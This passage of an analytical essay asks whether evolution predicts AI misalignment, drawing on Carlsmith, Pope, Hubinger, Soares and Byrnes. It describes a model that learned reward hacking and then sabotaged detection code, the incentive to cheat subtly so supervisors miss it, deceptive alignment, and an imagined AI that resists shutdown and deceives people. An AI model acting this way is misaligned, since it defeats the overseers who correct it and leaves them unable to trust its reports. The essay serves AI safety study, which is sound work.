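The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed following the rules about as often as before. This clearly shows that a model can understand an objective without reliably acting on it. It is not a case of deceptive alignment, because nothing suggests that the model was hiding a lasting goal, and the conflicting examples had directly trained it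 to make the other choice.

Documents about a rule were also a poor substitute for fine-tuning examples of it. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% of the time if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

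Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. Baines and colleagues used it instead of imitation to train another model on the ambiguous voyages. When this model answered without reasoning first, it mostly chose the cheapest crew, and reading about the charter made little difference. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

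Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, in a simple fictional setting, and AI companies may have better methods. Results elsewhere are mixed, according to Baines and colleagues. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on documents about a model's principles improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. But Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

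Baines and colleagues found that the effects of reading about good behaviour were fragile, which is discouraging for developers who hope such reading will make up for flaws in later training. But the effects of reading about maximising profit were fragile too, and a few examples of following the charter reversed most of them. In these experiments, later training could override a bad influence as well as a good one, provided that it included cases where the two motives led to different choices.

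## AI developers watch and correct training

In the experiment with the AI clerk, 164 training examples were enough to change which motive guided most of the model's choices, but someone had to write them. Natural selection had no one to make such corrections. It had no intended result to compare with the actual one, and it acted only through which organisms left offspring. If a person's desires stopped serving fitness halfway through life, natural selection did not adjust them.

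Unlike evolution, AI developers have intentions and can act on them throughout training. They can read a model's answers, test it in situations they invent, change the reward, add or remove data, and return to a copy saved before a problem appeared. Suppose engineers had run human evolution because they wanted people to care about having descendants. They could have given early humans contraceptives before anyone had invented them, seen how people used them, and rewarded those who chose to have children anyway.

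Carlsmith concedes this difference in a parenthesis while answering the objection that humans seek power only because of their evolutionary history. In the strongest version of the objection, training an AI not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard if developers are actively trying to, and he adds "(evolution wasn't)". He also expects training to select strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see.

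But he doubts that this would be easy. The AIs he is concerned about make plans and understand what power would do for them. If such an AI had a faulty goal that power would serve, training would have to keep it from ever considering seeking power while leaving the rest of its planning intact, which he calls "a delicate dance". He compares this with how rarely people consider murder as a way to get what they want. Their upbringing may have taught them not to, but murder would also defeat most people's purposes, and he expects people to consider it much more often when it would serve them.

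Carlsmith also notes that some AI training resembles evolution more closely than usual, such as training in large simulated environments with many agents, or in the league of competing players used for AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II. Even in these cases, people choose the rules and the reward.

### The remedies Carlsmith lists

Carlsmith divides the developers' task into two parts. They have to build a system whose goals do not lead to harmful power-seeking in some set of situations, and they have to keep the system within that set. The more situations the set includes, the less they have to rely on keeping the system within it.

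Developers can train an AI on human feedback to control its goals. For this to work, the feedback must not require unrealistic amounts of human labour, must cover behaviour that people can't directly understand or whose consequences they haven't yet seen, and must not give the AI a reason to mislead the people who rate it. Carlsmith cites an AI that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object, and instead learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

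Developers could also try to give AIs short-term goals. An AI that cares only about the next hour has little use for power that takes years to acquire. Carlsmith thinks this might help, partly because a goal's time limit may be easier to check than its exact content. But people will want AI to do long tasks, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, and training on such tasks will probably produce longer-term goals. Developers could instead penalise actions with large effects, forbid lying or give weight to laws and ethical rules, but they would still have to define these constraints well and get the AI to care about them.

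Developers can also limit what an AI can do. A system that is good at medical research but bad at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general one, and much less dangerous. Developers can also keep a system's parameters fixed after training, which makes it less likely to pick up new abilities while it works. However, general systems are convenient and may be the most efficient way to automate jobs with little training data, such as running a company. Some narrow abilities, such as hacking computers or designing viruses, can also be dangerous by themselves.

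Developers can also control an AI's circumstances. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own money and not his employer's. The employer pays Bob for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This works without changing Bob's goals, but it might fail if Bob were better at hacking or avoiding detection. Controls on AI would have to improve as AI becomes more capable, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

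Testing is most reassuring when an AI's later situation resembles its tests. Carlsmith points out that this is hard to arrange, because gaining real influence after release puts an AI in a new situation, and the AI might notice. Contraception put humans in a similarly new situation. Developers can prepare for such a change in ways that evolution could not, but they have to do so before they have seen what the AI does with its new options.

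Carlsmith thinks some combination of these remedies might well work, though all of them face problems. Most of the remedies have no counterpart in human evolution, so it offers little evidence about whether they will succeed.

### Comparing training with a human lifetime

Some critics think the evolution argument compares the wrong things. Pope (2023), who puts the chance of disaster from AI at around 5%, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that analogies with evolution provide almost no evidence about how hard it is to give AI good goals. He divides human and AI learning into three levels.

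| What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Determines how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores the results of learning | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies them to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of the network |

Natural selection changes the genome, while gradient descent changes a model's parameters. On this view, evolution resembles the research field that designs training methods, and a human lifetime resembles a training run. Researchers try network designs and reward functions and keep those that work. The resulting training code and the data together produce a trained model, much as a genome and a lifetime of experience produce an adult.

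A person's desires mostly form at the middle level, which selection can influence only from above. Pope allows some exceptions. Genes directly set up some circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, and they influence values by shaping what the brain finds rewarding. But he thinks it would have been an enormous coincidence if this influence had made people want genetic fitness. He compares that to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only change the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

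The evolution argument treats humans as if they had trained in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one. Pope replies that each brain starts learning afresh, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. Two systems that learned from different data will usually differ more than one system does when it moves between two settings. Treating ancestral and modern humans as one system therefore makes trained systems look less predictable than they are.

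Pope applies this to ice cream, Yudkowsky's example of a desire that evolution never intended. Selection favoured brains that found sugar, salt and fat rewarding. When a modern person eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond and the person becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how reward normally affects a learner. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. Pope admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions that they don't fully understand.

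Pope (2023) discusses sudden jumps in ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learner inside their training process, give it far more optimisation than the outer process and a reward with no reference to human values, and let it run without supervising or interrupting it. He compares this to building cars with land mines for hubcaps.

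Pope's comparison seriously weakens the contraception example as evidence about how a finished AI would behave in new situations, because people who grow up with contraceptives learn about them while their desires are still forming. The comparison also understates how much control developers have. They can change an AI's reward, but parents cannot redesign what a child's brain finds rewarding, so a child may enjoy bullying others whatever its parents do.

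### Where the new comparison still leaves a gap

Defenders of the evolution argument can also point to the human lifetime for support. People often don't want whatever would most strongly activate their reward circuits. For example, many would refuse heroin even if they were sure it would feel wonderful. If a lifetime is like a training run, then people are trained systems that do not simply pursue their own reward.

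Pope would accept much of this. He thinks that a trained system acquires tendencies to do the kinds of things that training rewarded, and that it almost never comes to want to maximise the training objective itself. Human brains, for example, get a lot of practice predicting what they are about to see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He later qualified this example, because some of the brain's rewards may be related to predictability, but he kept the general point.

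He therefore agrees with defenders that an AI might not pursue its training objective, but they disagree about whether developers can predict and shape what it will pursue instead. If developers reward honest answers and the AI comes to value honesty, its lack of interest in the reward does not matter. But if the rewarded answers were also consistent with some other goal, the AI might have learned that goal instead.

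Alternatively, a language model's training could correspond to evolution, and its work on a single long task to a lifetime. During the task, the model takes in new information and adapts its plans, usually while its parameters stay the same. It may work for hours without anyone checking each step, and it may find options that it never had in training. This restores part of the original comparison, because training shaped the model but ended before the model began acting by itself.

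Unlike evolution, developers can record what a model does, stop it, add the situations it handled badly to the next round of training, and release a corrected version. But these corrections may come too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

No single way of matching the levels is right for every purpose. The comparison depends on which feature of evolution gave people the wrong goals, and whether AI training shares it. If people ended up with the wrong goals because selection could not act on desires they learned during their lives, AI training does not share that feature. But if the cause was that several goals led to the same behaviour while selection was operating, the same thing can happen in a lifetime or a training run.

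In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the evolution argument, the character Simplicia objects that pessimists will not accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in a plan for safe AI, even though developers successfully train networks for very specific tasks. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks training cannot shape a system's goals at all. But success on a task doesn't show which goal produced it, as with the CoinRun agents, which also did what their developers wanted in every training level.

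### Selective breeding and domestication

Selective breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and can control their living conditions. Developers likewise choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards. The success of dog breeding is better judged by how well dogs behave towards people than by whether they try to maximise their genetic fitness, and most dogs rarely attack people unprompted.

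Breeding can also work quickly. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to produce tame silver foxes by letting only the tamest ones breed. Tameness was a trait he could observe, and within a few decades most of the resulting foxes were friendly towards people.

If AI training is like breeding, developers can expect to get much of what they select for, but also some traits they did not intend. Bulldog breeders selected for flat faces, and many bulldogs now have trouble breathing. The breeders could see the problem, but buyers liked the look. AI companies could also have reasons to leave a fault alone, even if they are able to correct it. They might reward a model for flattering its users because users enjoy it, even when the companies know that this makes the model less honest.

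Breeding is also much cruder than gradient descent, so dogs might underestimate how closely developers can fit a model to what they want.

In other respects, dogs make the problem look too easy. A dog doesn't understand the breeding programme, so it can't behave well just to pass. No breeder has had to evaluate an animal whose plans were too complicated to follow, and nobody has seen what a dog would do with much more power than its owner. Even if a superintelligent dog loved human company, it might replace its owner with an artificial one that was always willing to play.

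Domestication supports the claim that deliberate selection can produce friendly behaviour under familiar conditions. It is weak evidence about how AI systems would behave if they understood how people were selecting them, or if they gained options no domestic animal has had.

### How many rival goals training has to rule out

Developers can look for bad goals through adversarial training, in which they search for situations where a system might behave badly and train it on those. Hubinger and colleagues discuss using this to make the intended goal the one that training reaches most easily. For this to work, every goal that would otherwise be easier to reach must conflict with the intended goal in some situation where the system has an incentive to follow the intended one.

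Hubinger and colleagues then use a simple model in which a goal is easier to reach if its description takes fewer bits. There are 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n bits, counting the empty one, so a 20-bit goal has 1,048,575 shorter alternatives and a 30-bit goal has more than a billion. Because each extra bit roughly doubles the number, they conclude that ruling out every alternative gets exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. They expect this to be very difficult for a very complicated goal, "though not impossible".

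However, one new situation can count against many rivals at once, so ruling them all out can take far fewer situations than there are rivals. Putting a blue door in the maze, for example, counts against every goal that depends on the door being red. If each new situation eliminated half the remaining rivals, about 20 situations would be enough for a 20-bit objective.

A standard calculation from learning theory makes a weaker assumption. Suppose developers choose test situations at random, and a rival goal leads to the wrong behaviour in at least a fraction ε of them. The probability that it survives m independent tests is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If there are N such rivals, the probability that any of them survives is at most N times as large. To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

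m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For a million rivals, with ε and δ both set at 1%, this gives about 1,850 situations. A 40-bit objective has about a million times as many rivals as a 20-bit one but needs only about 3,230 situations. The number of situations needed grows roughly linearly with the length of the objective's description, so the exponential argument is weaker than it first appears.

But this calculation doesn't cover goals that cause trouble only in rare situations. If a goal leads to bad behaviour in one situation in a million, the same formula requires about 18 million random tests. A goal that matters only when an AI has a chance to take control of its own computers could easily be this rare. Developers can construct such situations deliberately, but they have to think of them and make them convincing.

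The calculation also assumes that developers recognise bad behaviour and that the system acts on its real goal during the tests. Deceptive alignment would break the second assumption, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could begin before adversarial training had corrected the goal. The number of possible goals is therefore less of a problem than the difficulty of creating situations that distinguish them and getting results that reflect the system's real goal.

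Developers might avoid some of this difficulty by selecting systems partly on their internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues consider a training process that proves facts about a system before accepting it. In 2019, they thought such methods were out of reach, mainly because researchers could not understand the inside of a network well enough. The checking process might also have to be better at finding problems than the system was at hiding them. If developers trained a second system to do the checking, they might need a third to check that the second had the right goal.

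Pope thinks this picture of a contest is misleading while developers are still shaping an AI's values. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a method that works, so he thinks a method that produces good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution.

He accepts that an AI with bad enough values would itself be an adversary, and he wants developers to avoid creating one. His argument is a good reason not to treat all of training as a battle, but it is less reassuring about a model that already has a harmful goal and understands its tests. A 1% failure rate could also be far too high if a single failure were catastrophic.

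### When penalties teach the wrong lesson

Ngo and colleagues argue that penalties can make misbehaviour subtler. As an invented example, suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly 60% of the time, earning 1 point for success and 0 for failure. If it cheats, it earns 1 point when supervisors miss the cheating and loses 1 point when they catch it. They catch 90% of crude cheating but only 10% of subtle cheating. On average, honest work earns 0.6 points, crude cheating loses 0.8 and subtle cheating earns 0.8, so training could push the model towards subtle cheating.

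Crude cheating earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so training discourages it. Subtle cheating earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 that honest work earns. Supervisors would see much less cheating, but mainly because the model had learned to cheat in ways they usually miss.

A larger penalty can fix this. If the model loses 5 points whenever supervisors catch it, subtle cheating earns only 0.4 points on average and honest work becomes the better choice. But if supervisors catch only 1% of subtle cheating, the penalty has to be more than 39 points. If they also wrongly accuse 2% of honest attempts, a 40-point penalty takes an average of about 0.8 points from honest work, which is more than honest work earns. Better detection is therefore more useful than harsher punishment, and no penalty helps with cheating that supervisors never detect.

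Researchers at Anthropic found that cheating on programming tasks could also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to do this, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the tricks would work. One trick was to end a program early so that it appeared to have passed its tests.

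The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. But it also began to behave badly in ways they had not trained it to, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, using human preferences about answers to chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled these prompts but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Developers who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that they had fixed the problem.

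Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to see itself as a system that breaks rules, just as someone can bluff at poker without becoming dishonest in general.

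Defenders of the evolution argument can point out that training on a narrow fault produced much broader ones, and that a standard correction hid some of them. Critics can reply that the researchers found the problem, tested several remedies, and removed most of it with a small change to the instructions. Human evolution had no equivalent of this process. The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, so its figures don't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary training. But the outcome did depend heavily on which situations the corrections covered and how the model interpreted the behaviour that earned reward.

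Developers can also refuse to release a model whose faults they have not managed to correct. If internal tests showed that a model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, and further training did not fix this, the company could still shelve it. This can prevent harm even when nobody knows how to give a model the right goal. However, it works only if the tests reveal the fault and the company is willing to delay or give up a product, and it does not protect against what the model does inside the company before then.

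## Timescales and cultural transmission

Developers can correct an AI only if their corrections keep up with its growing abilities. Natural selection did not keep up with humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in the past ten thousand years with brains that selection had hardly changed. Writers on AI risk often call this a difference in timescale, a term that covers three things: how much a learner gains from each update, how long it waits for feedback, and how fast individuals learn during their lives compared with how fast selection changes the next generation.

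Yudkowsky and Soares concede that evolution and gradient descent differ in how much is learned from each update. Hubinger and colleagues note that training can change a system's behaviour only after the fact. They also observe that developers in 2019 used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which limited how much a model could work out for itself. The concessions about culture are brief. Carlsmith lists culture's effects among his reasons to distrust a comparison between humans and AIs. Soares mentions that critics credit culture for human success, but he declines to argue the point.

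### How much evolution learns in a generation

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that natural selection gained only "a handful" of bits of information per generation. One bit is enough information to halve a set of possibilities. For this claim, they refer readers to a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams.

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in an earlier essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents in a stable population have 16 children, on average only two of the children reproduce. Getting from 16 to two takes three halvings, so selection can supply at most 3 bits. Yudkowsky puts the figure for mammals at about 1 bit, divided among all the genes under selection.

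*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) defends a general version of this limit. If each pair has n offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation over the long term. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when selection takes it from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different figure in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, fitness is the number of good bits in an organism's genome, and the fitter half of each generation breeds. Without sex, the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sex, children inherit new mixtures of their parents' bits, which gives selection new variation to act on. In random genomes of 100 million bits, about half the bits are good, with a standard deviation of 5,000 between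 individuals. Removing the less fit half raises the average by about 4,000 good bits. The possible gain therefore grows with the square root of the genome's size.

Worden objects that fitness does not add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme doesn't work, however good the others are, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. Good variants also have to arise before selection can spread them.

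These are fair criticisms of MacKay's model, but they do not establish Worden's own limit. The biologist Motoo Kimura had equated the cost of selection with the information gained, and according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), this relation holds for asexual populations but fails when sex recombines genes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that covers both cases:

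information gained per generation ≤ k × M × C, where C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

M is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. In its formula, x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness relative to the average.

Suppose half of a sexual population of 10,000 has genes that give it 1% more offspring than average, and the other half has 1% fewer. C is then about 0.00007, and the limit is about 1.4 bits per generation. If the differences are 10%, the limit is about 144 bits. Real populations may accumulate much less information than the limit allows, and Hledík and colleagues find that selection approaches the limit only when it acts weakly on each gene. Much of the effect of strong selection is on how fast a gene spreads rather than whether it spreads. They say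 this is why earlier limits, including Worden's, were so much stricter.

A handful of bits per generation is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a mathematically certain one. Yudkowsky used the speed limit to argue that the useful part of the human genome fits into 25 megabytes, then added a warning that his simulation did not confirm the limit. He still thought about 1 bit per generation fitted the evidence, because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

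There is no agreed way to measure how much a model learns from one step of gradient descent, but the training text sets an upper limit. If a batch contains a million tokens, and the model's predictions leave an average of 2 bits of uncertainty about each, the batch holds about 2 million bits that the model could not predict. Most of this may be useless detail, but even if the model kept only a thousandth of it, it would gain 2,000 bits in a step that might take seconds.

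The gap is narrower in reinforcement learning. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An AI that gets one such reward for a full day's work learns very little from it. AI training still has the advantage, because developers can run thousands of attempts at once and the model has already learned a great deal from text. But that advantage is smallest on long tasks, which are the risk papers' main concern.

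### How long feedback takes

An update that helps a learner a lot can still come too late. Hormonal contraception has been available since about 1960, or roughly three human generations. Suppose a gene variant makes people with access to contraception want more children, and carriers therefore have 10% more children than others. If 1% of the population carries the variant today, it will take about 48 generations, or nearly a thousand years, to spread to half the population. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 460 generations, or more than 9,000 years.

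Modern birth rates show what people do before selection has had time to respond, not which desires would survive if selection continued under modern conditions. A developer who finds a comparable fault in an AI may be able to retrain it within weeks. Soares grants that people have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee problems and adjust training.

Some feedback on AI is slow too. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but it may take years to learn whether its advice was good for someone's career. Fast gradient steps matter little while developers are still waiting to learn whether the behaviour they rewarded was good.

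### When training produces a system that searches

The remaining timescale concerns learning within a lifetime. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. On these assumptions, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that for most AI in 2019, it made sense to do most of the optimization during training and leave the model with a set of well-tuned rules, because training used far more computation than running the finished model. Chess and Go were exceptions, because the best programs searched for moves while they played.

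Their toy model of inner optimization describes this trade-off. Training chooses x to maximise

(P − f(x))/N + x.

N is again the number of situations, P is the total optimisation that training can apply, x is the amount of searching the system itself does in each situation, and f(x) is the optimisation needed in training to build a system that can do that much searching. Hubinger and colleagues measure P in bits and take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

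For illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. The slope of the expression is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero when x = N/2. Training can't use more than the available P, so x can't exceed 100.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Optimisation per situation | Without any search | Share that comes from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100% |

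With ten situations, search improves the result by only a quarter of one per cent, so training might never produce a system that searches. With a thousand situations, such a system does ten times as well as one that relies on preparation.

The amount of training also matters. If P rises to a million while N stays at 100, the best x is still 50, but the total is 10,025, and search again contributes only 0.5%. A process that gains little from each update, as evolution does, benefits more from producing something that can learn for itself. In this model, the concession about bits weakens the inference from human brains to trained networks. But developers have also greatly widened the range of tasks, which strengthens the inference.

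The model leaves unclear what counts as a separate situation, since the same method may solve two mazes that differ at every turn. If one rule works in many situations, preparation takes less effort than the model assumes. The effort f(x) might also depend on how varied the situations are. Hubinger and colleagues ignore this possibility, arguing that search is much the same procedure everywhere.

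They also note that a system's computing power sets an upper limit on x. For example, with 100 situations and a limit of 10, the best total is 109 instead of 125. Reasoning models raise this limit.

Two omissions matter more for the evolution argument. The model doesn't represent what the system is searching for, so it can't show whether the goal will be right. It also assumes that a system keeps nothing it worked out in earlier situations, whereas humans retain and pass on what they learn through culture.

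### Why abilities might outrun goals

Soares illustrates the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not, with an imagined company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulated worlds. The company teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game and finds that they answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that making AI safe was easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It keeps its skills but now resists being shut down and deceives people when that helps.

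Soares expects this because several things push an AI towards accurate thinking, but he thinks nothing comparable pushes its goals towards those of its developers. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, since the same logic lies behind all of them. A false belief also leads to failed plans, whatever the planner wants. Planning can even work against what training instilled, because a capable planner will notice that it can't achieve much once it is switched off.

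Soares doesn't assume that an AI redesigns itself, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He also doesn't expect slightly weaker AIs in the hands of larger organisations to restrain the leading one, because one species far surpassed all the others.

The argument about what holds goals in place doesn't depend on human history. It could be right even if AI improved steadily over decades, although people would then have more time to notice the problem. Soares's evidence that the change will be sudden comes mainly from human history, and this is the part Pope disputes.

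### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope attributes the human jump in capabilities to culture, which preserved some of the learning that had previously been lost when each individual died. Some animals copy one another, as chimpanzees do when learning to crack nuts, but they accumulate little knowledge across generations. Human brains had been improving gradually, and culture sped up progress enormously without any large change in the brain.

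Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture. That leaves 120,000 of 1.2 billion brain updates for each step of selection, so he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This estimate treats one brain update as about equal to a whole generation of selection. If selection could gain 10,000 bits in a generation, as in MacKay's model, and each brain update gained one bit, culture would be only 12 times faster. Human bodies have changed slowly over the past ten thousand years, which fits Pope's assumption better, and his explanation doesn't depend on the exact figure.

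AI training has much less of this waste. A language model starts with an enormous amount of accumulated human text, and developers use most of their computation on a single large training run rather than on millions of small ones that they throw away. They do start each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about 11% as much as the newest, so saving all of that work would not produce a sudden leap. If the factor were three, the saving would be about 50%, still far less than in the human case.

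Pope concludes that nobody should use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. His conclusion would follow if the start of cultural transmission explained the whole jump in human abilities. A commenter on his essay doubted that it does, because humans seem to have made another leap once enough people with modern minds came together. Perhaps something about human intelligence, and not just the first use of culture, makes such leaps possible.

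A simple calculation shows how gradual improvements in culture could produce a leap of this kind. Suppose each generation discovers an amount of knowledge x and keeps a fraction r of what the previous one knew. Knowledge then levels off at x/(1 − r), which is 2x if people keep half, 10x if they keep 90%, and 100x if they keep 99%. Going from 90% to 99% may take only slightly better teaching or record-keeping, but it multiplies the total by ten. The calculation ignores that knowledge makes further discoveries easier, which would strengthen the effect. The result supports Pope's view that culture mattered more than any sudden change in brains, but it also means that a modest improvement in an AI's memory could have a disproportionately large effect.

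### Judging ideas as well as passing them on

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that AI training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to support detailed predictions. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on those that do. Language models can absorb ideas in bulk, but without good judgement a group of them could accumulate nonsense, much as misleading AI-generated pictures have filled search results.

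Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly in two other ways. AIs might contribute so much to AI research that each generation speeds up the next, or they might gather their own training data, for instance by running biological experiments faster than people can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the one humans went through and easier to study in advance.

Byrnes objects to treating new data as the limit on learning. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. In experimental fields too, some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements. An AI with good enough judgement could therefore make a lot of progress before anyone saw it collecting data. How much depends on the field, since nobody can discover by thought alone how a new drug affects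 the liver, for example.

Pope also expects AI safety methods to keep working as AI becomes more capable. He lists eight such methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven technical advances, such as better ways to divide computation between a model's size and its training data. He does not expect any of the advances to stop any of the methods from working, although he wants researchers to test this. These advances are a weak test of Soares's prediction, since they mostly make training more efficient or effective. None of them lets a system keep learning on its own for months after its developers have finished with it.

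### Reasoning, memory and exchange between AI agents

In 2023, Pope pointed out that AI developers had little use for a fast learning process inside a slow one. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used 10 to 40 times more computation in its fast inner loop than in its slow outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. Reasoning models have since made computation during a task useful again. A model may now generate many thousands of words of reasoning before it receives a single reward.

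Long reasoning before each reward resembles a lifetime of learning between two steps of selection, but the proportions are different. If a model writes 100,000 tokens before each reward, it takes 100,000 steps, while the brain in Pope's comparison takes 1.2 billion. Gradient descent can also act directly on the reasoning by making each word more or less likely, whereas selection never had access to anyone's thoughts. And the model begins each task with everything it learned in training, rather than with the mind of a newborn. Long reasoning alone therefore recreates only a little of what Pope considers unique to evolution.

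Memory makes AI systems more like human cultural transmission. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the language models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia, who remember events up to a certain date but not what someone told them yesterday. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called a network that could store information from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical". As a simple substitute, developers have since let AI agents write notes to a file and read them when they start their next task. Agents can also share files and message one another.

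Byrnes wrote that the public models of his time couldn't build on their own judgements to any significant degree, because they lost whatever they worked out in a conversation when it ended. This is no longer true of agents that keep notes, although notes are a much weaker form of learning than changes to the parameters. An agent may not find the right note, and it can read only a limited amount before it starts work.

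The discarded work could be the kind of large reserve that Pope says AI lacks. Models solve huge numbers of problems for users, and most of what they work out is not passed on. If agents could pool it, they might improve quickly without a new training run. But much of this work may be of little use to anyone else, because it repeats what the model already knew or concerns one person's files. Developers also already put some of it back into training by having models write or correct text for later models. Nobody has shown how much useful knowledge remains to be saved, so the size of any jump can only be guessed.

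Notes that agents exchange would also avoid some of the correction that training provides, because gradient descent changes only a model's parameters. Developers can read the notes and delete bad ones, but this becomes harder as the notes multiply, or if agents start using abbreviations that people can't follow.

### What culture does to goals

So far, the concessions about timescales and culture have mostly weakened the prediction of a sudden jump. Their effect on the claim about goals depends on whether a wrong goal shows in behaviour. If it does, faster feedback and more information per update give developers a chance to correct it before it does much harm.

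Culture raises a more basic problem for the evolution argument, which treats human goals as products of selection. People learn many of their aims from one another. Monks and nuns have kept up a celibate way of life for many centuries without children to inherit it. An ideal that spreads through teaching can last as long as it attracts new followers, whatever it does to their fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that culture helped shape human values.

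If culture accounts for much of the gap between human aims and genetic fitness, the gap is weaker evidence about the goals a training process instils, but better evidence about what can happen after training, when minds keep learning from each other.

Byrnes develops this possibility in a story in which a deliberate designer takes the place of evolution. Ev, a demigod, designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a desire to explore, checks that these work well in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people have the same drives but live in ways she never expected. They explore invented worlds in video games, take drugs to change the appetites she gave them, and care where Jupiter is in the sky.

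Ev's drives worked in the conditions she tested, but people then kept creating new conditions for themselves. Byrnes thinks AIs that can invent technologies and develop new ideas might surprise their developers in the same way, even if the developers had chosen every drive with care. He also sees a trend in the human changes toward things that stimulate inborn drives more directly. Ice cream, television and fentanyl all do so more than anything Ev's first humans had.

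The story avoids Pope's main objection, because Ev is an engineer rather than a blind process. But she was away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes grants that supervising AIs while they work would make a considerable difference. He is less hopeful about testing in advance, since developers can't test how an AI will respond to ideas that nobody has had yet. The story therefore applies best to AIs that run companies or research programmes for long periods without anyone approving each new step.

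Optimists reply that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a devastating plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that learned such judgements from people could have sensible preferences about things it can't yet do. Pope adds that a language model's values come much more from its training data than from its design, and human text contains judgements about a far wider range of situations than Ev's list of drives.

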